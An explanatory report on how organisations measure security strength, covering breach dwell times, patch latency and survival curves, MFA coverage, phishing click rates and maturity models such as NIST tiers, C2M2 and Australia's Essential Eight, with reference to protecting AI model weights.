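These statistics leave out companies that never hired the investigator and, like all breach records, intrusions that nobody noticed. This year's dwell time figures exclude a spy who broke in three years ago and is still undetected. If the spy is discovered, the case will enter the record with a dwell time of more than 1,000 days.

A rise in ransomware can shorten the median dwell time even if no defender improves, because attackers often notify the victim themselves. They did so in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, so the attackers chose when many of those dwell times ended.

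An invented sample shows both effects. An investigator starts with seven cases: three of ransomware, one of ordinary data theft (20 days) and three of espionage (90, 120 and 400 days).

| Sample | Dwell times in days | Median, all | Mean, all | Median, espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 4, 5, 20, 90, 120, 400 | 20 | 92 | 120 |
| Four more ransomware cases | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 20, 90, 120, 400 | 5 | 60 | 120 |
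| Original, plus two old spying cases newly found | 3, 4, 5, 20, 90, 120, 400, 500, 700 | 90 | 205 | 400 |

In the second sample, the median falls by three quarters, although the spies stay hidden as long as before. In the third, every figure gets worse because the defenders have found two intruders they had missed for well over a year.

CISO MAG reports that Mandiant attributed the fall in median dwell time from 56 days to 24 in 2020 partly to better detection and partly to a surge in ransomware and extortion. When the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose to 175 days a few years earlier, Mandiant's Stuart McKenzie pointed out that investigators had uncovered more intrusions several hundred days old. McKenzie said that finding them was good news, "but it increases the dwell time statistic" (quoted in Bisson, 2018).

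SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* reports that the overall median dwell time fell from 24 days to 21 in 2021, while the median for intrusions that companies found themselves rose from 12 to 18. The improvement came from intrusions reported by outsiders, where the median fell from 73 days to 28. Mandiant counted ransom notes as outside notifications, but ransomware cases became slightly less common that year, so a surge in them cannot explain the drop. In 8% of the investigations, intruders had been present for more than a year and a half.

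Ransomware probably lowered the median dwell time only modestly in 2025, when it made up 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Even if all those cases had dwell times under 14 days, excluding them would move the median only from the 50th to the 56.5th percentile of the full set of investigations.

Mandiant gives two explanations for the latest rise, from 11 days to 14. Kutscher attributes it to attackers getting better at evading defences, while the report cites the number of espionage and North Korean cases. The second explanation fits the other figures somewhat better. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the attackers Mandiant saw, and companies that found intruders themselves did so in nine days, down from ten the year before. The overall rise is therefore weak evidence that companies have become worse at detection.

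### What one organisation's dwell time can show

An assessor cannot use the industry's median dwell time to judge a single company, and the company's own median will be based on very few cases. Suppose a company has found five intrusions, with dwell times of 1, 2, 6, 30 and 200 days. The median is six days, but if the five are a random sample of all its intrusions, the confidence interval for the true median, at about 94%, runs from one day to 200. They are unlikely to be a random sample, because the best-hidden intrusions are the least likely to be found. A company with no recorded intrusions may have excellent defences, or it may be unable to detect intrusions.

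Who found the intruder and how far back the logs go are more useful than the dwell time alone. If a company's own staff found an intruder after two days, and its logs go back far enough to establish the date of entry, its monitoring evidently works against that kind of attacker. A dwell time of 80 days is less reliable if the company keeps logs for only 90, because the intruder may have entered long before the oldest surviving log.

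Attackers can steal data even when dwell time is short. In Sophos's cases, attackers typically took data about 79 hours after the attack began, and the victim noticed less than two hours later. That dwell time of about three days is well below the 14 days Mandiant reports. SecurityWeek similarly reports no consistent relationship between dwell time and the harm a breach causes.

An assessor can avoid most of these problems by staging the intrusion. Mandiant advises companies to hire red teams, who imitate real attackers, and to time how long defenders take to detect and respond to them. According to Google Cloud, Mandiant's own red teams needed five to seven days on average to reach their objectives in 2023, when the median dwell time was ten days.

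If a slow outbound connection gives a developer 17.5 days to notice that someone is copying its weights, a red team can test whether staff notice in time. If staff caught all 20 of 20 staged thefts, the true detection rate would probably be at least 83% for thieves like the red team. To learn anything about a state's chances of stealing the weights unnoticed, the developer would need a red team that hides as well as the intruders who used BRICKSTORM.

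## Patch latency, MFA coverage and phishing click rates

A red-team exercise takes weeks to plan and run, so few organisations can hold one every month. Between exercises, security managers rely on figures they can collect routinely: how quickly staff install patches, how many accounts require multi-factor authentication, and how many employees click links in simulated phishing emails.

### Patch latency and the machines left unpatched

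Patch latency is the time from a fix's release to its installation. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls it the "patch gap". The simplest summary is the average delay across installed fixes, but this omits the machines that still lack a fix, which are the ones an attacker can exploit.

Suppose a firm has ten machines with the same flaw, and the vendor releases a fix on day 0. The firm patches six of them, on days 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 20. It retires one unpatched machine on day 8, and the other three are still running unpatched on day 30. The average delay for the six patched machines is 7.8 days, and it will stay there if the firm never patches the last three. If the firm patches one of them on day 200, the average will rise to 35 days, so patching a machine makes the firm's score worse.

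A survival curve avoids this by showing what share of machines remain unpatched as time passes. Medical researchers use the same method to follow patients, some of whom are still alive when the study ends. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies its standard form, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, to the time that developers take to fix flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. For patching, the estimate is:

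*S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every patching day up to t*

Here *d* is the number of machines that receive the fix on that day, and *n* is the number that were still unpatched and under observation just before.

| Day | Event | Unpatched machines just before (*n*) | Estimated share still unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One patched | 10 | 90% |
| 3 | One patched | 9 | 80% |
| 5 | One patched | 8 | 70% |
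| 7 | One patched | 7 | 60% |
| 8 | One retired | 6 | 60% |
| 10 | One patched | 5 | 48% |
| 20 | One patched | 4 | 36% |
| 30 | Observation ends | 3 | 36% |

The retired machine counts in *n* only while the firm can observe it. The median delay is now ten days, and more than a third of machines are still open to attack at the end of the month. The method assumes that machines that drop out would have been patched as quickly as the others. If the firm retires machines because they are too old to patch, the curve is too optimistic. The curve also omits any machine the firm has lost track of.

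Measured patch latency also depends on the starting point. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) describes a five-year study of 8.4 million computers that measured from the day a flaw became public. Other measurements start when a scanner first finds the flaw on a machine, so a firm that scans once a month can leave a machine unpatched for four weeks before any delay appears in its figures.

### How long fixes take

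One of the largest sets of patching records comes from Qualys, a company that sells scanning software. Qualys analysed more than a billion records for Verizon's annual report on breaches (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The records cover flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the American cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Qualys counts "instances", each roughly one flaw on one machine.

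In 2025, 35% of instances of a flaw were still open 28 days after CISA listed it, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of being fixed soon. But the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days, so a manager who tracked only the median would have seen no change.

Abbasi attributes the decline to volume. Organisations fixed more instances than in any earlier year, but the total had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can keep up. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the survival curve does not depend on it.

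Verizon's figures look much worse than Qualys's nine-day median. CyberScoop reports that the 13,000 or more organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. The two medians probably differ because Qualys times each instance separately, while Verizon waits until an organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere. If a firm patches 95 of 100 machines within nine days and the last one on day 43, Qualys's method gives a median of nine days or less, and Verizon's gives 43 days. The longer figure is the better guide to security strength because an intruder needs only one unpatched machine.

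Both figures cover flaws that firms had a special reason to fix. For flaws in general, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) cites data from almost 300 companies, which took a median of 100 days to fix a flaw and 392 days to fix three quarters of them.

### Which flaws attackers use

Firms cannot fix every flaw quickly, and most fixes would not stop an attack. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. The share that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%, which would be roughly 1,400 of the 2026 flaws.

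An average patch time that gives every flaw the same weight can make a firm look fast when it is slow to fix the dangerous ones. Suppose two firms each have 100 flaws, five of which attackers will use. One firm fixes the 95 harmless flaws in three days and the five dangerous ones in 60, for an average of 5.9 days. The other fixes the dangerous flaws in two days and the rest in 30, for an average of 28.6. The first firm looks almost five times as fast, even though it leaves the dangerous flaws open 30 times as long.

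Estimates of the share of flaws that are exploited vary, but exploited flaws are a small minority in every count. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of studies that compare security controls with real incidents, cites an estimate of about 5%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, far fewer than VulnCheck's percentage implies, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not calculate exploited flaws as a share of published ones. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published even if attackers' behaviour stays the same. Catalogues also record when they listed a flaw instead of when attacks began.

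Severity ratings are a poor guide to that minority. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* compares two flaws from 2023 that both scored 9.8 out of 10. Attackers used the flaw in a payment plug-in for websites the day after someone published a working exploit, but took almost three months to use the one in Fortinet network devices because it was much harder to exploit. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* argues that legally requiring every flaw to be patched within a set number of days would waste effort, and that limiting the requirement to "severe" flaws would also misdirect effort because the usual severity score is unreliable.

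CISA's catalogue is more useful, but CISA adds a flaw only after attackers have exploited it. Some organisations try to predict which flaws CISA will list. Abbasi reports that they fixed 63.7 million instances before listing in 2025, 30% more than in 2024. The total number of instances grew faster, so the share fixed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

### When attacks start before the patch

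Mandiant's "time-to-exploit" is the average number of days between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw (Help Net Security, *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*). A negative value means that, on average, attacks came before the patch. The figure was 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2021 and 2022, five in 2023 and −1 in 2024. Kutscher puts the 2025 estimate at −7.

The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it does not mean that attackers exploit a typical flaw a week before its patch. It also combines zero-days with flaws that attackers first exploited after the patch. If attackers first exploited seven flaws 16 days before the patch and three flaws 14 days after it, the average would be −7 days, but a firm that patched within two weeks would still fix those three in time.

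A few extreme cases can change the average considerably. Mandiant's figure of five days for 2023 left out 15 flaws with unusually long delays, and including them would have raised it to 47 days, according to prog.world. Dates of first use are also uncertain because victims often do not disclose them, or give only a month or a quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. The six-day drop between 2024 and 2025 is therefore less informative than the share of exploited flaws that attackers used before a patch existed, which was 97 of the 138 that Mandiant studied for 2023.

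Faster patching shortens only part of the exposure to a zero-day:

*exposure = time from first attack to patch release + patch latency*

If attacks begin 16 days before a patch is released, a firm that takes nine days to install it is exposed for 25 days. Installing it in one day would cut that to 17 days, a reduction of only about a third. Installing the patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Kutscher reports that the BRICKSTORM backdoor routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up.

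Quick patching still keeps out attackers who arrive later. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the fix came out in July 2025, and three more did afterwards, according to Help Net Security. These later attackers are becoming more important. Greig reports that Google found the rise in exploitation in 2026 came from attackers quickly weaponising serious flaws, without a large increase in new zero-days. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to compare programs before and after a patch to find out what it fixed.

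Silvanovich, of Google's flaw-finding team Project Zero, now thinks it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attacks start as soon as a patch appears. Project Zero's policy had allowed users 30 extra days to install a fix, but Silvanovich writes that this delay is no longer meaningful. If attacks do start that soon, every day of patch latency is a day of exposure to anyone who can use the AI tools.

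Patch latency is least informative about the attackers who matter most to a developer with valuable model weights. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. They linked at least ten to Chinese espionage groups and nine to criminals, and linked more to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups. The count excludes any zero-days that nobody noticed. Even a firm that installed every patch within an hour of its release would have had to rely on its other defences until then.

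### What MFA coverage counts

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) asks for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. MFA coverage is the share of accounts or logins that require it. A firm can raise the figure by leaving accounts out of the count. If all 1,000 employees use MFA but 200 contractor and shared accounts do not, coverage is 100% of employees but 83% of accounts. The firm might also count people who have registered a phone, even if the system seldom asks them to use it. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* notes that a firm can keep MFA painless by requiring it only for a few purposes, such as administering the network, and by letting browsers stay logged in indefinitely.

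Even a complete count of accounts with MFA can overstate protection, because websites need a way to let users back in when they lose their phones. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) examined the published account recovery instructions of 1,303 websites and tested the procedure on 71 sites. On many of those 71, access to the linked email account was enough to bypass MFA and turn it off.

### Account-level studies of MFA

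In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues, all of whom worked at Microsoft, studied Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists manually reviewed a sample of sessions from these accounts and identified 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without.

The specialists could not review every account, so the researchers used a method from epidemiology, the benchmark multiplier:

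*estimated total = confirmed cases ÷ share of all cases that the confirmed ones represent*

For accounts with MFA, the share was about 2.6%, so the estimated total was 1,525 ÷ 0.026, or roughly 59,000 compromises. For accounts without MFA, the total was about 7.1 million. These totals represent 0.0079% of accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of accounts without it, so the compromise rate was 99.22% lower with MFA.

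Nobody assigned MFA to these accounts at random, and a company that requires it probably takes other precautions too, so MFA may not be responsible for all of the protection. Meyer and colleagues also examined a group where this matters less, 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks, and about 113 succeeded. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time and Microsoft's own app just under 1%. Meyer and colleagues call text messages 40.8% less effective, but that figure is the relative difference between the failure rates, and both methods stopped more than 98% of attacks.

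Most attempts to use leaked passwords are probably opportunistic. In 2019 Doerfler and colleagues studied attempts to take over Google accounts and distinguished between types of attacker. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that device-based MFA stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted ones. Meyer and colleagues give 96% for phishing but the same figure for targeted attacks. If each attempt independently had a 24% chance of success, an attacker who targeted five employees would have a 75% chance of getting into at least one account.

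### Why organisations seem to gain less

Marsh, an insurance broker, compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims and found a much smaller benefit from MFA. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports the 2023 results, in which a higher score means a stronger link with fewer claims. Hardening systems, for example by switching off unneeded features, scored 5.58, staff training 1.76 and email filtering 1.56. MFA scored 1.44, the lowest of the eleven controls, and stayed last when Marsh combined three questions about how companies used it.

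Uneven roll-out could explain part of the gap. Suppose a firm has 1,000 accounts, each compromised independently at Microsoft's rates. With MFA on all of them, the chance of at least one compromise over the five months is about 8%. With 95% coverage, which a manager might regard as nearly finished, it is 44%, because the 50 unprotected accounts produce most of the risk.

The attackers may also differ. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests that Marsh's clients may be large organisations that attract skilled intruders, who can take over a victim's phone number to receive the codes. The drop from 94% to 76% in Google's data is consistent with this, but the review cites no comparison of the attackers in the two samples.

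Marsh's test looked at each control separately and did not adjust for anything else, so its results could be biased in either direction. Another study in the review found that ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom in 69% of cases, against 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help anyone restore files, so it was probably a sign of a better-run company. That kind of bias would make MFA look more useful than it is, so it cannot explain Marsh's low figure. But if the most heavily attacked companies were the most likely to adopt MFA, it would look less useful than it is.

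The two results may be consistent, because MFA mainly prevents claims that start with a stolen password. If 31% of claims start that way and MFA prevents 99% of those, total claims would fall by about 31%. Companies without MFA would then claim 1.44 times as often as those with it, which is Marsh's figure. The 31% was chosen to match that figure, so the example doesn't prove this explanation. But it shows that a control can stop nearly all attacks of one kind and still reduce total claims by much less.

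### Calls to the help desk

Attackers increasingly get around MFA by talking to people. Of the 2025 intrusions where Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in, 11% began with voice phishing, in which attackers telephone their victims. Only software exploits were more common, at 32%. Email phishing fell from 14% to 6% in a year.

Help Net Security describes a group that calls company help desks, poses as an employee and asks for a new password and a change to the MFA settings. If the help desk agrees, the codes go to the attacker's phone, and the account still counts toward MFA coverage. Other attackers steal the cookies that keep a browser logged in. These often work even after the user logs out, and the thief is never asked for a second factor. In several breaches, intruders who already had access created administrator accounts exempt from MFA.

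Mandiant's percentages suggest that an assessor should call the help desk and ask for a reset, which would reveal a weakness that MFA coverage does not measure. The percentages do not measure how often MFA fails, because nobody counts the calls that help desks refuse.

### Trials of phishing training

The click rate is the share of staff who click the link in a simulated phishing message. Many companies use it to judge their training. They often show a lesson to anyone who clicks, which is called embedded training.

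Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees, whom they had randomly assigned to different kinds of training or to none. The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average than that of the untrained employees. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference.

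Most employees spent less than a minute on the lesson. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later, but people who finish a lesson may already be more careful. The study randomized who was offered training, so the 1.7-point difference is the better estimate of what a company gains by offering it.

An earlier field experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. It found that embedded training did not make them more resistant to phishing and could even make them more susceptible. One possible reason is that the lesson gave them a false sense that the company was protecting them. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that any benefit came from the phishing test reminding employees that phishing exists, since they seldom read the lesson.

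Lain and colleagues had more success asking staff to report suspicious messages. Employees kept reporting throughout the period, and the company could detect new campaigns quickly without too much extra work. For a large organisation, quick detection may matter more than the click rate. If 1,000 people receive a message, cutting the rate from 4% to 2% reduces the expected clicks from 40 to 20, but the attacker may need only one. An early report lets the company block the link and reset passwords before more people respond.

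### Correcting for difficult messages

The wording of a message affects the click rate far more than training does. In the San Diego trial, fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about updating an Outlook password, while roughly 31% clicked on one about the employer's holiday policy. The difference of about 29 percentage points is 17 times the average effect of training. A company can therefore lower its click rate by sending a less convincing message.

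The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) created the Phish Scale to rate how hard a phishing message is to recognise. An assessor counts the message's cues, such as spelling mistakes, a strange sender's address or an urgent threat. The assessor then judges how well the message fits the recipients' work, because an unexpected invoice is more convincing to an accounts clerk than to a nurse. Messages with few cues and a close fit are the hardest to recognise.

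The Phish Scale lets a company compare click rates for messages of similar difficulty, though it does not adjust the overall rate for difficulty. Suppose half of a company's spring messages are hard, with a click rate of 16%, and half are easy, with a rate of 6%. The overall rate is 11%. In autumn, only a tenth of the messages are hard, and the rates rise to 17% for hard messages and 7% for easy ones. The overall rate falls to 8%, although employees did worse on both kinds. With the spring mix, the autumn rate would have been 12%.

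Rozema and Davis (2025) tested the scale on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. The click rate rose from 7% for easy messages to 15% for hard ones, and training had no significant effect. The ratings still depend on an assessor's judgement, especially about how well a message fits people's work. Two companies with the same click rate at the same rated difficulty may therefore not have equally careful staff.

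### When an indicator becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Each of these indicators is easy to manipulate. A security manager who earns a bonus for a click rate below 5% can get it by sending the Outlook message. A manager with a patching target can fix the easy flaws first and remove old machines from the inventory, and one with an MFA target can reclassify shared accounts so they no longer count.

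The link between fast patching and fewer insurance claims can also break down without any cheating. Companies that patch quickly make fewer claims, perhaps partly because their staff also run the rest of the network well. Once insurers reward fast patching, a badly run company can buy software that installs fixes automatically. Its patch latency will then match a well-run company's, but the rest of its network will still be badly run.

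A target can still do good if meeting it honestly is easier than gaming it, and independent sampling helps to ensure that. An outside assessor could choose 60 machines at random and check each for the latest fixes. If all 60 had them, at least 95% of the firm's machines would probably be up to date. The assessor could also test MFA by trying to log in to a random sample of accounts, and could choose the phishing messages so that the manager doesn't. The list of machines would have to come from the assessor's own scan of the network, because a sample from the firm's inventory would miss any machines the firm had removed from it.

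## Maturity tiers and the judgements behind them

Maturity models grade how a firm organises security work such as patching, which gives some idea of whether that work will continue. An assessor who checks 60 random machines can find out whether a firm's patches are up to date that day, but not whether they will still be up to date next year, after the person who runs the patching has left. Liyanage, Arachchilage and Russello (2024), in *SoK: Identifying Limitations and Bridging Gaps of Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Models*, trace maturity models back to one from the early 1990s that graded organisations on their processes.

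### NIST's four tiers

The best-known tiers belong to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a guide that any organisation can adopt voluntarily. Version 2.0 came out in February 2024, and NIST (2026) was still issuing guides to it in August 2026. The framework lists outcomes that an organisation might aim for, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The tiers describe how rigorously the organisation manages its risks. NIST (2024) describes each tier separately for governance and for day-to-day management:

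| Tier | Governance | Day-to-day management |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Partial | Leaders set priorities ad hoc, without formally considering objectives or threats | Staff handle risks case by case and know little about risks from suppliers |
| 2: Risk Informed | Managers approve practices but may not make them policy everywhere | Staff know the risks, but share information informally and respond to supplier risks inconsistently |
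| 3: Repeatable | Leaders set formal policies and update them as threats and technology change | The whole organisation uses consistent methods, and its agreements with suppliers set security requirements |
| 4: Adaptive | Executives weigh cyber risk alongside financial risk and budget for predicted threats | The organisation learns from past incidents and warning signs, and acts on supplier risks in near real time |

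The Tier 4 description mentions a timely response to "evolving, sophisticated threats", but it includes no test of whether the organisation could withstand one.

An organisation can place itself in a tier without an outside assessor. According to NIST's quick-start guide to the tiers (NIST, 2024), leaders generally choose the tier their organisation should meet after considering its threats, legal duties and resources. If they choose Tier 2 for the "protect" function, for example, staff record how well each part of that function currently fits the Tier 2 description and what would have to improve. The organisation may use NIST's descriptions, adapt them or write its own. Two suppliers that both report "Tier 3" may therefore have used different definitions, and one may be reporting a goal rather than its current practice.

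In its *Cybersecurity Framework Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the first version, NIST stated that the tiers "are not intended to be maturity levels". They were meant to help an organisation decide whether it had integrated cyber risk well enough into its wider risk management. In its later *CSF 2.0 Concept Paper*, NIST acknowledged that organisations were nevertheless using tiers to measure the maturity of their programmes, sometimes for individual outcomes. It promised to clarify how tiers relate to maturity models, but declined to provide a separate maturity model for the framework's outcomes. The 2024 guide advises against choosing tiers for individual outcomes. NIST also encourages an organisation to move up only when its risks or legal duties call for it or the benefits justify the cost, so a low tier isn't necessarily a failure.

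Jones (2023), in *NIST CSF v2.0 Concept Paper Feedback*, objected that organisations cannot compare themselves reliably unless they share scoring criteria or a single provider scores them all. Jones chairs the FAIR Institute, which promotes the risk analysis method behind the Open Group's taxonomy. He also called it a "leap of faith" to assume that a maturity score shows how well a control works. He wrote that mature processes often make controls work better, but that maturity is not the same as effectiveness.

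### C2M2

The US Department of Energy built its Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2) from more than 350 specific practices in ten domains, such as access management and incident response, according to the department's C2M2 web page. An organisation gets a separate maturity indicator level (MIL) for each domain, from MIL0 to MIL3, and no overall score.

In the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, Version 2.1* (2022), the MIL2 practice for logins is that "stronger credentials, multifactor authentication, or single use credentials are required for higher risk access", which includes administrators' accounts and remote logins. At MIL3, "multifactor authentication is required for all access, where feasible". An organisation can apparently meet the MIL2 practice without any multifactor authentication, if it has stronger credentials of another kind. At MIL3,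 the organisation can decide which systems to exempt because of the words "where feasible", and even a few exemptions can leave most of the risk in place.

Higher levels also require the organisation to manage each domain more formally. MIL2 requires written procedures and enough money, people and tools. MIL3 adds policies, named people responsible for the work, staff with the right skills, and a record of how effective the work is.

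The levels are cumulative, so an organisation reaches one only if it performs every practice at that level and below. The access domain has 35 practices, of which eight are at MIL1, 17 at MIL2 and ten at MIL3. A firm that performs 34 of them and omits only the MIL3 practice of requiring MFA everywhere is at MIL2. If it instead omits only the MIL1 practice of keeping a log of who enters its buildings, it is at MIL0.

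Organisations normally rate themselves at a workshop, where staff agree whether they have implemented each practice fully, largely, partially or not at all, and "largely" is enough to pass. The Department of Energy designed the workshop to take one day for a single business function. Covering 350 practices in eight hours would leave less than a minute and a half for each, which is enough time for participants to share what they know but not to examine logs or test logins.

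In July 2026 the Department of Energy added a guide to help organisations list the threats they most need to plan for. The levels themselves do not specify what kind of attacker an organisation should withstand.

### Ratings by inspectors general

US law requires the inspector general of each federal agency, a watchdog independent of the agency's managers, to evaluate its information security every year. Inspectors use five levels:

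1. Ad Hoc: the agency has no formal policies, and staff react to problems as they arise.
2. Defined: the agency has written policies, but staff do not follow them consistently.
3. Consistently Implemented: staff follow the policies, but the agency does not adequately measure whether they work.
4. Managed and Measurable: the agency measures how well its policies work and changes them accordingly.
5. Optimized: the policies are part of normal routine, and the agency regularly updates them.

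Level 4 is the usual threshold for an effective programme. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services, reported that a department was rated "Not Effective" with level 3 on its core metrics and level 1 on its supplemental ones. To move from level 3 to level 4, an agency must measure its own performance. The level descriptions do not specify how good the results must be or how strong an attacker the agency must keep out.

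Inspectors judge 20 core and five supplemental metrics. The set is the same for fiscal year 2026 as for 2025, according to Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026). Many offices hire outside firms to do the evaluations. RMA Associates evaluated the small Gulf Coast council, while EY audited the much larger health department. If one firm judges more strictly than the other, equally secure agencies can get different ratings.

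### Australia's Essential Eight

The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, ties its maturity levels to attackers' skill. Its model covers eight protective measures that it chose, including patching, multi-factor authentication, backups and restrictions on which programs can run. In the November 2023 version, level one is meant to counter attackers who use widely available tools against anyone vulnerable. Level two is meant to counter attackers who spend more time on a target and on making their tools effective. Level three is meant to counter attackers who adapt to the victim's defences and rely much less on public tools. An organisation that falls short of level one is at level zero.

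The required controls become stricter to match. At level one, the second factor for a login can be a code that a fraudster might talk an employee into revealing, but from level two, staff need a method that resists phishing. The Directorate advises organisations to reach the same level on all eight measures before trying for a higher one, since an attacker can exploit whichever is weakest.

This design comes closer than the American schemes to a claim about strength, because an organisation at level two can name the attackers it has prepared for. RAND uses a similar design for model weights. But matching controls to attackers depends on expert judgement, which the Directorate bases on its experience of investigating incidents and testing networks. An organisation can reach a level by showing that it has the controls, without testing them against an attack of the corresponding skill. The Directorate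 also warns that even level three will not stop an attacker who is willing and able to spend enough time, money and effort on one target. A state that wants a particular developer's weights may well be such an attacker.

### What an average hides

On a scale of 0 to 4, an organisation that scores 4 on nine practices and 0 on a tenth averages 3.6, which rounds to the top level. If the tenth is closing the accounts of people who leave, an intruder with a former employee's password may not need to get past any of the other nine.

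The US Small Business Administration received uneven scores. FedScoop reports that the agency's inspector general rated incident response at level 5, three other domains at level 3, and six, including access management and supplier security, at level 2.

| Organisation | Scores | Average | Most common level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented firm A | Nine at 4, one at 0 | 3.6 | 4 | 0 |
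| Invented firm B | Six at 4, four at 3 | 3.6 | 4 | 3 |
| SBA | One at 5, three at 3, six at 2 | 2.6 | 2 | 2 |

The two invented firms have the same average and the same most common level, although only one is missing a practice altogether. The SBA's average would round to 3, but more than half of its domains are at level 2.

Inspectors' reports combine scores in different ways. For the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), OPM OIG (2025) used weighted averages of the domain scores and arrived at level 2, although it found that the agency carried out its risk management strategies consistently. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) rated the Environmental Protection Agency at level 4 overall after finding that 19 of its 25 metrics were at that level, though it still identified deficiencies. If the other six metrics had all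 been at level 1, the count would still have been 19, but the simple average would have been 3.28.

Decimal places can make these scores look more precise than they are. The Department of Housing and Urban Development's Office of Inspector General gave the department 3.13 on 20 metrics. In a simple average of 20 metrics, raising any one by a level adds 0.05, whether it concerns training plans or administrators' passwords.

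Jones recommends using the lowest score when controls depend on one another. In his example, an organisation scores 2 for issuing login credentials, 3 for auditing them and 1 for revoking them. The average is 2, but he considers 1 the accurate score because all three have to work.

The lowest score is sometimes the wrong summary, because the effect of a missing control depends on where it sits. Suppose each level-4 control stops 90% of attempts and a level-0 control stops none. If firm A's ten controls guard ten separate entrances, an attacker who finds the unguarded one always gets in. If they are ten independent layers on a single route, an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting past the nine working controls. Real layers often share weaknesses, so the true chance would be much higher, but still far below certainty. The average score is 3.6 in both cases, so an assessor needs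 a map of the possible attack routes, as well as the scores, to tell them apart.

Combining scores that serve different purposes causes another error. Jones points out that an earlier version of NIST's framework filed several recovery practices under "protect", and that organisations then used the "protect" score to estimate how likely an attack was to succeed. Recovery practices limit the damage from an attack but don't make it less likely to succeed, and they are of little use against the theft of model weights.

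### A maturity model for metrics

Even a well-combined score can mislead if the organisation cannot see its own network properly. Lippmann and Riordan, in *Threat-Based Risk Assessment for Enterprise Networks*, describe a maturity model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built for security metrics themselves. The laboratory developed 11 metrics, each for one kind of threat, and every metric passes through the same levels:

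1. At the checklist level, the organisation confirms that it has the tools and procedures for continuous monitoring.
2. At the capability level, it measures whether its observations are frequent, accurate and complete enough to estimate risk.
3. At the operational risk level, it multiplies the value of the assets under attack by the probability that the attack succeeds.

One metric measures the risk from attackers who exploit known software flaws, which depends on how long each flaw stays open. Suppose a firm scans 70% of its machines once a month. It has no scan data on the other 30%, and it misses any flaw that appears and disappears between scans. Its risk figure would be meaningless, however carefully calculated. Lippmann and Riordan hold that an organisation cannot compute risk accurately until its capability scores are good.

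Another metric covers insiders who use their legitimate access to steal data. It considers staff screening, users' roles and privileges, and whether sensitive tasks need two people. Patching every known flaw immediately could in principle eliminate the risk from those flaws, but the insider risk never reaches zero because anyone can decide to act maliciously. No maturity level removes that risk for a developer whose engineers can read the model weights.

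The researchers also designed the scores to motivate administrators. Low numbers are good, because the US State Department had found that this encouraged more improvement than a school-style mark out of 100. A good score becomes harder to earn over time, which keeps up the pressure to improve but also means that an administrator whose score stays the same for two years may have become better at security. A graph in the article shows security rising as a metric matures. Lippmann and Riordan call the curve "notional", so it illustrates their expectation and is not evidence that the method works.

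### Evidence on agreement and prediction

Neither NIST's framework nor C2M2 has published figures on how closely assessors agree or how well the ratings predict breaches. The Department of Energy could not easily produce such figures for C2M2, because it never collects data from the self-evaluations it helps with. That policy probably makes participants more candid, but it also means the department can't compare participants' maturity levels with later incidents, even though organisations have requested one version of the self-evaluation tool more than 3,500 times.

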